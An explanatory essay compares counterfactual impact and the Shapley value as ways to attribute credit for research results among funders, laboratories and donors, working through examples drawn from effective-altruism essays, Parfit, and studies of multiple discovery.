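# Attributing credit for research progress among funders and projects

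## What does it mean to say that a funder caused research progress?

Attributing credit for research means deciding how much of a result to assign to each of the people, projects and funders behind it. Government agencies do this when they account for their budgets, foundations when they choose whom to support again, and individual donors when they compare charities. It is difficult because a typical finding draws on several grants, instruments and databases that somebody else paid for, and earlier work.

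For example, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured what happens to scientists when a rival team publishes the same discovery first. Hill and Stein acknowledge a US National Science Foundation fellowship programme that supported them both and a National Institute on Aging grant that supported one of them. Their main evidence comes from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 molecular structures, mainly of proteins, contributed by laboratories around the world. If losing any one of the three would have prevented the paper, then the foundation, the institute and the archive could each truthfully report that the paper would not exist without them, and a reader who added up their reports would count three papers instead of one.

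Double counting occurs when several contributors each claim the same result, so that their claims add up to more than the result. How much it matters depends on what the credit is for. A funder deciding where to give its next dollar wants to know what difference that dollar would make, and for this purpose the contributors' claims don't have to add up to the total result. A prize committee, or a board judging what its past grants achieved, has a fixed amount of money or praise to hand out, so it needs credit shares, which divide the whole of a joint result among its contributors. Much of the disagreement in this field comes from using an answer to one of these questions to answer the other.

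The usual tool for the funder's decision is counterfactual impact: the value of what happened minus the value of what would have happened without the funder or project in question. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values* writes it as a formula:

Counterfactual impact of an agent = Value(world) − Value(world without the agent)

The measure is popular in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. David Manheim's *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's defence of it: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done".

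The second term in the formula must account for how everyone else would have acted without the funder, which may differ from what they did. The essay *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* warns that people often mistakenly hold everybody else's behaviour fixed, and so overlook money that a grant attracted or drove away.

### When every contributor is necessary

The same essay considers a case of joint necessity. A donor called Victoria hears about effective giving from one organisation, finds a good charity through another, and gives $1 million. She would not have given the money without both organisations. Victoria and the two organisations each have a counterfactual impact of $1 million, which makes $3 million in claims for a $1 million gift. According to the essay, all three figures are correct, but it is a mistake to add them. Each figure measures how much less would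 have been given if only that party had been absent. The combined impact of the three is how much less would have been given if all of them had been absent, which is also $1 million.

As a point of logic this is right. But the claims also guide behaviour, and in a comment on the essay Rohin Shah gave an example in which they seem to guide it badly. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for one $2,000 project worth 15 units of value, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If a half-funded joint project yields nothing, the total value produced is:

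| | Bob backs the joint project | Bob backs his own project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice backs the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice backs her own project | 10 | 20 |

If both donors fund the joint project, each can claim 15 units, because the project fails if either withdraws. Their claims sum to 30, but the project is worth only 15. If they fund separate projects, each can claim only 10, and their claims sum to 20, which is what the two projects are worth together. Each donor can therefore claim more by funding the joint project, even though it produces less in total. *Shapley values* concludes that donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will end up with 15 units in total.

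That conclusion is too quick, because both outcomes in the table are stable. If Bob funds the joint project, Alice does more good by joining him (15 units against 10). If Bob backs his own project, Alice's $1,000 would do nothing in the joint one, so she should back her own. If she thinks he will fund the joint project with probability *p*, her money is worth an expected 15*p* units there and 10 units in her own project, so she should join him only if *p* is above two-thirds. Counterfactual reasoning leads to the worse outcome only when each donor is fairly confident that the other will back their own project.

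In *What We Together Do*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) analysed a puzzle with the same structure, which he took from Donald Regan. Two people do best if both choose B, second best if both choose A, and badly if they choose differently. Parfit thought this was only a slight problem in practice, because the best outcome is the obvious one to coordinate on. He thought that even someone who believes the other person is equally likely to choose A or B should choose B. He allowed one exception, in which a credible joker might tell each person that the other will choose A. Both would then choose A, and Parfit blamed the joker rather than the theory.

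Grantmakers may face cases like Parfit's joker more often than he supposed. *Counterfactual credit assignment* gives an example in which Alice and Bob save three chickens in total if both press a red button, and two each if both press green. Alice thinks Bob is 99 percent likely to press red, so she presses red. Bob sees this and then has good reason to press red too. Each claims credit for all three chickens, making six in total, but they have saved only three when they could have saved four. A well-known foundation that commits early to a large joint project could influence other funders in the same way. Larger groups are also easier to mislead. *Shapley values* describes twenty people who can each do 10 units of good alone, or together carry out a project worth 100 units that needs all of them. Each person has more expected counterfactual impact by joining if there is more than a one-in-ten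 chance that the other nineteen will all join. If everyone reasons this way and joins, the group does 100 units of good instead of 200.

Shah's critics replied that if Alice's choice draws Bob's money away from a better use, that loss belongs in her own counterfactual impact. Shah agreed that a perfect calculation would include it, but restated his complaint to say that the impact estimates organisations actually produce leave such losses out. So the dispute is less about the definition of counterfactual impact than about whether anyone counts these losses honestly.

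### When no contributor is necessary

The opposite error occurs when a result is overdetermined, meaning that it would have come about even if any one of its contributors had been missing. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so on a strict reading each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Dividing by the number of contributors would have corrected Alice and Bob's sums, but it still gives Newton and Leibniz zero.

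Manheim offers the Covid-19 vaccines as a modern case. By the end of 2020, regulators had authorised the Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines. Had any one of them not existed, there would still have been two good vaccines. In hindsight, the impact of each therefore seems small, yet nobody would say that vaccine development achieved little. Manheim concedes that the comparison with calculus is imperfect, since three manufacturers can make more doses than two.

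One solution is to judge each programme by what its backers could have known at the start. Manheim supposes that three teams each have an independent 50 percent chance of developing a vaccine. A given team makes the difference only if it succeeds and both others fail, a 12.5 percent chance. These chances add up to 37.5 percent across the three teams, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 percent. The gap can affect decisions. Suppose a working vaccine is worth three times the cost of one programme. If each team counts only its 12.5 percent chance of making the difference, it expects to return 0.375 times its cost and stays out. No vaccine is developed, even though a single team working alone would have an expected return of 1.5 times its cost.

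A commenter on Manheim's essay pointed out that the 12.5 percent figure assumes the other two teams are certain to try, so it is wrong if they are making the same calculation. The commenter added that if all three teams want the same thing, they can talk to each other and agree on how many should go ahead. This is a good answer for three organisations that know one another, but a weaker one for a field of several hundred laboratories that keep their plans to themselves.

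Parfit changed his mind about overdetermination. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined two gunmen, X and Y, who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot would have killed him. Neither makes any difference, given what the other does, yet both plainly act wrongly. Parfit's solution was to judge the acts as a set. An act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set that together causes harm, and an act that benefits nobody can be what someone ought to do because it belongs to a set that together brings a benefit. By 1988 Parfit had withdrawn this and argued that each act could be judged on its own, by what the person had reason to believe when acting. On the later view, the funders of Newton and Leibniz (had there been any) would both have made a sound grant if neither funder knew of the other man's work. That each grant made zero difference is known only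 in hindsight, so an award committee should not use it to judge the decision to fund.

### Money that follows money

A grant also changes what other funders do. Leverage is money that other funders add because one funder gave. Displacement, which donors also call funging, is money that other funders hold back or move elsewhere for the same reason. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* illustrates both with the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bednets. *Shapley values* adds the numbers missing from that example.

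AMF commits $1 million to a distribution of nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would otherwise have spent on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, AMF's counterfactual impact is its own $1 million plus the $400,000 from Gates, minus the $200,000 of good that the Gates money would have done anyway, or $1.2 million. The Gates Foundation's impact is $400,000, since AMF would have gone ahead without it. Together, the two impacts total $1.6 million, but the nets are worth only $1.4 million, because both funders count the $200,000 gained by moving the Gates money to nets.

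Charities that advertise leverage often do worse than this by claiming the whole $400,000. The correct figure depends entirely on what the other funder would otherwise have done with the money. If Gates would have spent it on something as good as nets, AMF's leverage adds no value, and if Gates would have spent it on something better, the leverage is a net loss.

To illustrate displacement, suppose that the UK's Department for International Development would have put $500,000 into the distribution if AMF had not funded it. Because AMF pays, the department spends that money on something half as valuable. AMF's impact falls to $750,000: its $1 million, less the $500,000 that the department would have given to nets, plus $250,000 for what the department did instead. The department's impact is $250,000. The two claims add up to $1 million, but the total good done is $1.25 million. Leverage makes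 the sum of claims too large and displacement makes it too small, so no fixed correction works for both.

As a partial test, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2016) traced what happened to distributions that AMF had discussed but not funded. In 2012 AMF considered funding 500,000 nets for Togo but signed no agreement. The Red Cross and the United Nations Foundation contributed money to fill the gap, but as far as GiveWell could tell, the distribution came at least 18 months late, and areas with less malaria went without nets in the meantime. On its blog, GiveWell concluded from the cases it examined that AMF was not primarily displacing other money for nets. If it had been, other funders should have stepped in fairly soon after AMF withdrew. The inference is reasonable, though the distributions that AMF dropped may differ from those it kept. Economists have since looked for displaced money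 in research funding, among applicants to the US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest public funder of biomedical research.

### Results that would have come later

The answer to "would it have happened anyway?" can also be "yes, but later", as in Togo, where the nets came late. This is usual in research, so the relevant quantity is the speed-up, which is how much sooner a result came because of a contribution. If a result is worth 10 units a year and somebody else would have reached it two years later, its funder's counterfactual impact is 20 units. Over thirty years the result is worth 300 units, but 280 of those would have arrived without the grant.

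The estimate is only as accurate as the guess about the delay. If the next team was equally likely to have taken two years or ten, the expected impact is 60 units, three times the first figure, even though the result itself is the same. The calculation also treats the years as independent, so it understates the value of a speed-up that lets other researchers begin their own work sooner.

Hill and Stein describe a race in which the delay was recorded. Teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University were both working out the structure of the enzyme cytochrome P450cam bound to its partner protein. Leiden collected its data in February 2012 and Irvine in September. Irvine submitted its structure to the Protein Data Bank on March 27, 2013, a week before Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure on June 19 and Leiden's on August 21. The Leiden team wrote that the position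 Irvine had found was "essentially identical" to theirs. At 10 units a year, the 63 days between the releases are worth about 1.7 units to Irvine's funders. Both teams gained far more than that in recognition. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and received 39.

### How often would someone else have got there?

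In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that multiple discovery is the norm in science and that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation". *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes this as "Merton's Hypothesis". *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that part of his evidence was the work of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. If Merton was right, funders of science do little more than make discoveries happen sooner.

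The evidence for such a general claim was thin. Merton had 264 cases, and the largest collection, which Dean Simonton spent a decade compiling by hand, had 1,434. A list of multiple discoveries, however long, cannot show what proportion of all discoveries were multiple. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to get better evidence from citation records. They used a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a given paper without also citing the works it built on. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced its main predecessor. They took 12,564 influential papers with high scores, published between 1900 and 2020, and looked for "siblings", meaning other papers that had replaced the same predecessor. For instance, Alan Turing's 1937 paper and Alonzo Church's 1936 paper both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

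The method Li and colleagues use supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that breakthroughs come in multiples and are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Two papers that supersede the same predecessor are not necessarily the same discovery. As a check, Li and colleagues report that a disruptive paper and its main predecessor share a field 62 percent of the time, against 1.5 percent by chance, but papers on the same subject can have different findings. Their result on the spread of multiples is more useful to a funder. Merton's model predicted a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent random events produce. In four datasets Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, in which a few ideas attract many discoverers and most attract few. The chance that someone else would have made the same discovery therefore varies enormously between topics, and an average is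 a poor guide to a given grant. Even Li and colleagues say that funding has a role "to shape how and when" breakthroughs happen.

Studies of celebrated work find high rates of independent discovery. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 annotated papers from a collection of Nobel Prize-winning work and classed 64 of them as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which doesn't show whether a rival would have made it. The other 34, or 43 percent of the 80, acknowledged an independent discovery by someone else. The rate seems to be lower for less famous work. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the academic literature, finds independent discovery relatively common for ideas "we know will be big" and much less so for the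 rest. This is plausible, since more researchers are likely to work on a problem that is obviously important.

The Protein Data Bank allows a more reliable count, because scientists must submit a structure before they publish it and the archive keeps it secret until release. Hill and Stein could therefore identify teams that had finished the same work without seeing each other's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. For these projects, we can almost observe what would have happened without the winner. The second team would have published the discovery, usually within months.

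The 5 percent is a minimum, because it leaves out teams that lost before they had submitted a structure and teams that would have taken up the problem some years later had it stayed unsolved. In structural biology, a question has one right answer and most laboratories use the same technique to reach it, so close duplicates are probably more common there than in fields with vaguer questions. Scientists also overestimate the risk of losing a race. The 822 who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of losing one between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the rate in the records was 3 percent. A funder who asks researchers how close their rivals are should therefore expect them to overestimate the threat.

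Hill and Stein also find that the losing paper in such a race receives about 44 percent of the citations that the two papers collect between them, whereas economic models of these races generally assume that the winner takes everything. The split depends partly on reputation. A well-known laboratory gets 65 percent of the citations when it beats an obscure one, while an obscure laboratory gets 46 percent when it beats a well-known one. Dividing credit almost evenly is a defensible way to reward two teams that did the same work, but it would be a badly misleading guide to what either team's funding changed.

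### Why shares of a total mislead a decision-maker

Parfit listed using shares for everything as the first of five "mistakes in moral mathematics", and *Reasons and Persons* gives two rescue cases against it. The mistake is tempting because counterfactual claims do not sum to the total.

In the first, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are ready to save them by standing on a platform to raise a lift. I could join them as a fifth, or go elsewhere and save ten other people on my own. On the share-of-the-total view, I should join, because each of the five rescuers would then save twenty of the hundred lives, which is more than ten. But ten people would then die needlessly, since the other four would have saved the miners without me.

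We can revise the view by subtracting whatever my joining takes from the others' shares. Without me, each of the four has a share of 25 lives, and with me, each has 20. I reduce their shares by 20 in total, which cancels my own 20, so the revised view implies that I should save the ten. Parfit's second case shows that this revision is not enough. Only four people can carry out the rescue, all four are needed, and I am one of them, but I could instead save fifty other people alone. My share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so the revised view implies that I should save the fifty. If I do, the hundred people die. To get the right answer, I must also count the 75 lives that I enable the other three to save, which brings my total to a hundred. Each of the other rescuers also has a total of a hundred. The theory of shares has then become a theory of counterfactual impact, and Parfit accepts that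 each of the four saves a hundred lives, "not by himself, but with the help of the others".

Alice can use the same reasoning when she knows what Bob has done. Suppose he has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and cannot take it back. Her money will now produce 15 units there or 10 elsewhere. If she credits herself with only half of those 15 units, she compares 7.5 with 10 and gives elsewhere, and the world loses 5 units. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes a more extreme case, in which a $2 contribution would make a project succeed and produce $1 billion of benefits, but the contributor would take only a billionth of the credit. That share is worth $1, so the contributor keeps the $2 and the project fails. Commenters replied that a proper division of credit would also account for what everyone's money could have done elsewhere, which might remove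 the absurdity. However, that correction is not needed just to decide whether to contribute the $2.

So for a single decision, with other people's behaviour known, counterfactual impact gives the right answer and shares can give a wrong one. A small donor can usually treat other people's behaviour as settled, but Manheim argues that a large funder cannot, because other funders watch what it does and adjust. His example is GiveWell, which has estimated how much less the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative would spend because of its own malaria grants, and discounted its impact accordingly. All of these bodies want fewer people to die of malaria, and they decide what to fund again every round. If each holds back in the hope that another will pay, counterfactual impact becomes a poor guide over many grants, even though it is correct for any one of them. To avoid this, Manheim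 prefers the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among everyone who helped to produce it.

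## How does the Shapley value divide credit, and should funders use it?

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for games in which players can form groups and share what they win. Like counterfactual impact, it compares the result with and without a contributor, but it does so for every order in which the contributors could have joined. A contributor's share is the average difference. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) described a player's value as the amount he or she can expect to add to those who came before, if all orders are equally likely.

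Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, writes the rule as a sum over every group S that includes contributor i:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here φᵢ(v) is contributor i's share, and n is the number of contributors. S is any group of them that includes i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the value the group would have produced on its own. The second bracket is how much i adds to the group's value. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, the number of orders in which three people can arrive, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the fraction of all n! orders in which i arrives after all the other members of S and before everyone else.

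### One laboratory and several funders

Suppose that a laboratory can produce a result worth 100 units with a grant from either of two funders, A and B. One grant is enough and another adds nothing. The laboratory can do nothing without money, and the funders can do nothing without the laboratory. The three can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Laboratory adds | Funder A adds | Funder B adds |
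|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Laboratory, B, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A, laboratory, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, laboratory, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, laboratory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, laboratory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

With n interchangeable funders, the laboratory is equally likely to arrive in any of n + 1 positions. It adds the full 100 units in every position except the first, when no funder has arrived yet, so its share is n/(n + 1). The funders divide the remaining 1/(n + 1) equally. With seven funders, the laboratory gets 87.5 units and each funder gets about 1.8.

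Shapley applied this argument from positions to a landlord and landless peasants. He also analyzed a market in which some traders own a left glove, others own a right glove, and only pairs are worth money. The owner of the only left glove gets 0.857 of the value of a pair when there are six right gloves, and 0.875 when there are seven.

In *Shapley values*, Sempere gives a hiring example with the same structure, in which an organisation has seven equally qualified applicants for one vacancy, worth 100 units once filled. He gives the organisation 85.71 units and each applicant 2.38, but those are the figures for six applicants. With seven, they add up to about 102, more than the 100 available, and the organisation's correct share is 87.5. His figures for the organisation's share with one, two and three applicants (50, 66.66 and 75) do follow the formula 100n/(n + 1), where n is the number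 of applicants.

Counterfactual impact would give the laboratory all 100 units and each funder zero, as long as there are at least two funders. The Shapley value is close to that split when money is plentiful, but gives the laboratory less as money becomes scarcer. If the laboratory needs grants from k of the n funders, it completes the project only when at least k of them have arrived before it, so its share is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). With seven funders, it gets 87.5 units if one grant is enough, 50 if it needs four, and 12.5 if it needs all seven, the same as each funder.

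The glove market extends this to a whole field. Suppose each project needs one laboratory and one funder, and is worth 100 units when completed. If there are as many funders as laboratories, each participant gets 50. With three laboratories and four funders, each laboratory gets about 64 and each funder about 27. With four laboratories and three funders, each laboratory gets about 27 and each funder about 64. The Shapley value therefore depends heavily on which input is scarce, and much less on who worked hardest or paid most.

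*Shapley values* applies the idea to Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work, under its earlier name of Open Philanthropy. The model has 500 projects of equal cost. If the foundation can fund 450 of them and nobody else has any money, it gets half the credit and the projects get the rest. In a second case, it can fund 250 and ten smaller foundations can fund 20 each, for the same total of 450. The large foundation's share then falls to 7.89 percent if each project is worth 1 percent less than the one ranked above it, and to 0.86 percent if a few projects hold most of the value. It still pays for more than half of the funded work, but its share is small because any of the eleven foundations could have paid for the best projects. By the rule for interchangeable funders, each foundation gets 1/132 of the credit for such a project, or about 0.76 percent.

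### The conditions that fix the formula

Many other rules could divide a result. The argument for this one is that it alone meets four conditions, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out:

- The shares sum to the total.
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- A contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Games add up: a contributor's share of two results taken together is the sum of his or her shares of each result taken separately.

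Shapley's own list had three conditions, because he combined the rule about non-contributors with the rule that shares sum to the total.

The laboratory example shows how the conditions lead to a single answer. We can build its values from simpler games in which a particular group produces 100 units if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. We first add a game for the laboratory and funder A to a game for the laboratory and funder B. With all three present, these two games give 200 units, which is 100 too many, so we subtract a game in which all three are needed. In each simple game, the conditions give each member an equal share of the 100 units and outsiders nothing. Credit adds and subtracts as the games do, so the laboratory gets 50 + 50 − 33.3 = 66.7 and funder A gets 50 − 33.3 = 16.7, as in the table. We can build any game this way, so the four conditions always determine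 a single division of credit.

Rejecting additivity may not change the answer, though it seems the easiest of the four conditions to reject. Serrano writes that it has the least normative content and mainly keeps the calculation simple. But in 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young dropped both additivity and the rule about non-contributors, required instead that a player's share depend only on what that player adds to each group, and still arrived at the Shapley value.

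For a funder, the more important condition is that the shares sum to the total. Dubey, Neyman and Weber studied rules that drop this condition in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*. They call it a natural requirement for fair division, but some rules are meant instead to describe a player's prospects in a particular role. A foundation choosing its next grant isn't dividing anything, so it has no obvious reason to require it.

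### The case for using it to choose grants

Sempere nevertheless recommends using the Shapley value to choose projects as well as to divide credit, arguing in *Shapley values* that donors who maximise it will do more good than donors who maximise counterfactual impact. The Shapley value gives Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for calculus, whereas counterfactual impact gives them none. Alice and Bob, the two donors with $1,000 each, would each get 7.5 units from their joint project and 10 from a project of their own, so maximising their Shapley values would lead them to fund separate projects.

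With two contributors, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it would have achieved alone and what it adds to the other. In the leverage example, the Against Malaria Foundation would have done $1 million of good alone and adds $1.2 million to what the Gates Foundation would have done, so it gets $1.1 million and the Gates Foundation gets $300,000. In the displacement example, the malaria charity gets $875,000 and the UK's Department for International Development gets $375,000. In each example, the two Shapley values sum to the good actually done, unlike the counterfactual figures.

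The Shapley value also divides responsibility for harm. *Shapley values* gives the example of ten people who each reproduce and release GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, when the first release does all the damage. If the damage is 10 million units, each person's counterfactual impact is zero, because the other nine would have caused it anyway, but the Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units.

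Sempere also argues that the Shapley value, by averaging over all orders, removes a donor's incentive to wait until others have committed. If a government builds vaccination clinics that people don't use, and a charity then sends reminders that bring them in, the charity appears to have caused all the extra vaccinations. If the charity had been ready first and had been waiting for clinics, the government would appear to have caused them. A donor who assigns credit this way has a reason to hold back in order to be the one who completes the project.

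Finally, Sempere points out that counterfactual claims can make good works look too cheap. Suppose saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator who finds the charity, a philosopher who makes it popular and a donor, and that each spends $5,000. Each can truthfully claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but together they spent $20,000. The Shapley value credits each with a quarter of a life, which implies the correct cost of $20,000 per life. This is a good objection to adding up claims across a field, but it is less relevant to the next donor. If the evaluator's research and the philosopher's books already exist and can guide another gift at no extra cost, saving the next life costs much less than $20,000, and a donor who relied on the Shapley figure might wrongly give elsewhere.

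### Does maximising your own share maximise the total?

*Shapley values* also gives an informal proof that donors who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together maximise total cost-effectiveness. The proof treats every dollar as a separate contributor, and dollars go to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar first, then to the next highest, until the money runs out. The order of the dollars makes no difference, so donors with whole budgets reach the same allocation, which maximises the total.

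The proof assumes that a project which offers a dollar a larger share also gains more from that dollar. This is false when the money is redundant. Suppose that funder A already pays for a project worth 10 units. Funder B can duplicate it, which adds nothing, or pay for a separate project worth 4:

| B's choice | Value with A only | Value with B only | Value with both | B's Shapley value | B's counterfactual impact |
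|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate A's project | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Fund the separate project | 10 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 4 |

A funder who maximises the Shapley value will duplicate A's project, and the world gets 10 units instead of 14. The waste grows with more funders. If each newcomer's alternative is worth 1 unit, funders will keep joining the project until it has nine backers, because the ninth still gets credit for 10/9 of a unit. The nine funders then produce 10 units, when they would have produced 18 if eight of them had funded their alternatives.

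Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, proved that this problem is general. They consider a creator who can obtain a result in several ways, some more valuable to society than others, and who picks the way that brings the most credit. A rule that meets Shapley's four conditions cannot adjust the creator's credit in light of the options not taken to ensure that the best option for society also brings the most credit. Under such a rule, credit depends only on the option taken and equals the creator's Shapley value for that option. In the table, any such rule must therefore give B 5 units for duplicating and 4 for the separate project.

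They also show how large the loss can be. A software engineer, for instance, can write a feature from scratch or build on an existing library. Suppose the version written from scratch is worth 1 unit, all of it due to the engineer, and the version that uses the library is worth 100, all of it due to the library. Under fair credit, the engineer gets 1 unit for the worse version and nothing for the better one. The loss has no limit, because the 100 could be any larger number. The example is stark because the model gives the engineer no credit for choosing well, which is the most useful thing he or she could do. But this omission is common in practice, where researchers seldom get much credit for deciding to use somebody else's dataset.

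As Doron-Arad and Mossel acknowledge, the theorem doesn't rule out using what might have happened to define the values of the groups. Suppose that without A, funder B would have paid for A's project itself, whatever B in fact chose. B alone is then worth 10 units in both rows of the table. Its Shapley value is still 5 if it duplicates, but (10 + 4)/2 = 7 if it funds the separate project, so B makes the right choice. The same correction works with any number of contributors. If we fix in advance what every smaller group would have done, B's decision changes only the value of the full group, and B's share rises and falls with the total.

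However, the correction also removes what made the Shapley value attractive, because B now ranks its options exactly as counterfactual impact would rank them. In Alice's example, if Bob is backing the joint project, the corrected rule gives Alice 7.5 units if she joins him and 5 if she doesn't, since either of them alone would have funded a project worth 10. She joins, and the two donors produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. Neither version of the rule, then, always maximises the total. The original avoids poor joint projects but rewards duplication, while the corrected version avoids duplication but can lead to the same poor joint projects as counterfactual impact.

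Some defenders of the Shapley value would say that B should leave A out of its calculation because A's grant is already settled. That also gives the right answer, but it leaves B as the only contributor, and *Shapley values* itself notes that a single contributor's Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact.

### What counts as one contributor?

Even when the Shapley value is used only to divide credit, the shares depend on how the contributors are listed. *Shapley values* gives figures for the vaccination example. An Indian state of 10 million people spends $60 million and vaccinates 30 percent of them. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) spends $100,000 on reminders, and the rate rises to 35 percent, so 500,000 more people are vaccinated. If the government counts as one contributor, it and the NGO split the credit for those 500,000 equally, so the NGO's share is 250,000 people at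 a cost of 40 cents each.

But the government consists of ministries, departments and agencies. If ten of them were all necessary, eleven contributors divide the additional vaccinations, and the NGO's share falls to 45,454 people at $2.20 each. The NGO sent the same reminders to the same people, but it loses more than four-fifths of its credit because the government is described in more detail. The government's combined share rises from 3.25 million people to about 3.45 million. The NGO still came out ahead of a government agency, at $2.20 per vaccination against about $17, although Sempere had expected it to look less cost-effective. But a 5.5-fold change in the NGO's cost per vaccination could easily reverse a comparison with another charity.

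Splitting doesn't always increase a group's share. Seven interchangeable funders of one laboratory together get an eighth of the credit. If they merge into a single foundation, the laboratory can no longer do without it, and the foundation gets half. Contributors therefore gain by being listed separately when all of them are necessary, and by being listed as one when they can replace one another. They can raise their share without changing what they did, for example by naming every department behind a success in an annual report, or by presenting a coalition of donors as a single fund.

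In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a variant of the Shapley value for contributors who belong to groups fixed in advance. The calculation uses only orders in which each group's members arrive one after another. In effect, the groups divide the total first, and each group's members then divide its share. If the ten agencies form one group, the NGO again gets credit for 250,000 people, no matter how many agencies the government is divided into. Other variants give contributors unequal weights, which could reflect their budgets. These variants work once everyone accepts the groups or weights, but someone still has to decide, for example, whether the National Institutes of Health is one funder or a collection of institutes.

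Shapley values also depend on whether the calculation includes those who did nothing. In the laboratory example, only one of the seven funders needs to pay, but all seven get 1.8 units of credit because each could have paid. Sempere's hiring example likewise gives the unsuccessful applicants as much credit as the person who got the job and did the work. If we leave out the funders who didn't pay, the one who did splits the credit equally with the laboratory, and its share rises from 1.8 units to 50. Leaving them out ignores how easily the laboratory could have found other money, but including them gives credit to six organisations that spent nothing. It would be hard to persuade a board that its foundation deserves a share of a result it declined to fund.

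### Values that nobody has observed

Once the list of contributors is settled, the formula needs a value for every possible group of them. Ten contributors form 1,023 groups, and each additional contributor roughly doubles the number. Usually only the group with all the contributors ever existed.

Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) ran into this problem in *From Citations to Contributions* when they tried to divide the credit for a research article between the article itself and the works it cites. They considered the Shapley value the natural rule in principle, but it requires the value of the article that the same researchers would have written with each possible subset of their references. For an article with 40 references, that means more than a trillion values, almost all of them for articles that were never written. They instead had language models estimate how much each section, paragraph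 and passage contributes to the finished text, and assigned the credit for passages that discuss earlier work to the works cited there. The resulting shares sum to the total, but they measure how important a reference is in the text, so an indispensable method mentioned in half a sentence might get little credit.

Missing values are a familiar difficulty in cooperative game theory. *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games* (Housman, 2001) extends the Shapley value to games in which some groups' values are unknown, with the aim of dividing the costs of a large joint project. Whether such a rule exists, and whether there is only one, depends heavily on which games it has to cover. The four conditions therefore constrain the shares less when data are incomplete, and two analysts could follow similar principles, fill the gaps differently and arrive at different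 shares.

The arithmetic is a smaller obstacle. A computer can average the results from several thousand random orders of arrival instead of all of them, and this is usually accurate enough. But sampling only helps if the value of any group is readily available. If a programme officer has to guess each value, such as what four of nine funders would have achieved without the other five, sampling would still require a great many guesses.

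The Shapley value works best where known rules determine the value of each group. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) applies it to the VQR, Italy's national research assessment, in which a university submits a selection of its researchers' publications. The value of any group of researchers is the best total score it could get from its own publications, which a computer can calculate. In one example, three researchers with several joint papers can score 45 points together, and their shares are 14.5, 14.5 and 16. Because the assessment's rules determine what each smaller group would have scored, nobody has to estimate how research would have gone without some of the researchers.

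Researchers have also used the Shapley value to divide credit for single papers among their authors. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes a method that Papapetrou and colleagues proposed in 2011. It divides one unit of credit for each publication among the co-authors, according to what each adds on average across all possible combinations of them. What an author adds is measured by the author's citations or another indicator of impact. This makes the calculation feasible, but it bases credit on each author's reputation rather than their work on the paper. A famous professor who read one draft would get more credit than an unknown student who ran the experiments.

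### A rule for credit, not for choice

Many people who accept the Shapley value as a way to divide credit reject it as a way to choose what to fund. Because the shares always sum to the total, a funder who wants to maximise everybody's combined share can maximise the total without calculating any shares. A funder who maximises only its own share may duplicate other people's work. On this view, the Shapley value is useful for judging a track record or dividing a prize, but funders should choose their next grants by better forecasting how other funders will respond. Manheim, who had recommended the Shapley value to large funders, accepted in a discussion of his essay that it was the wrong tool for choosing what to fund, and revised the essay. He still thought that advice to forecast better doesn't solve the problem of cooperation, because funders rarely know one another's plans.

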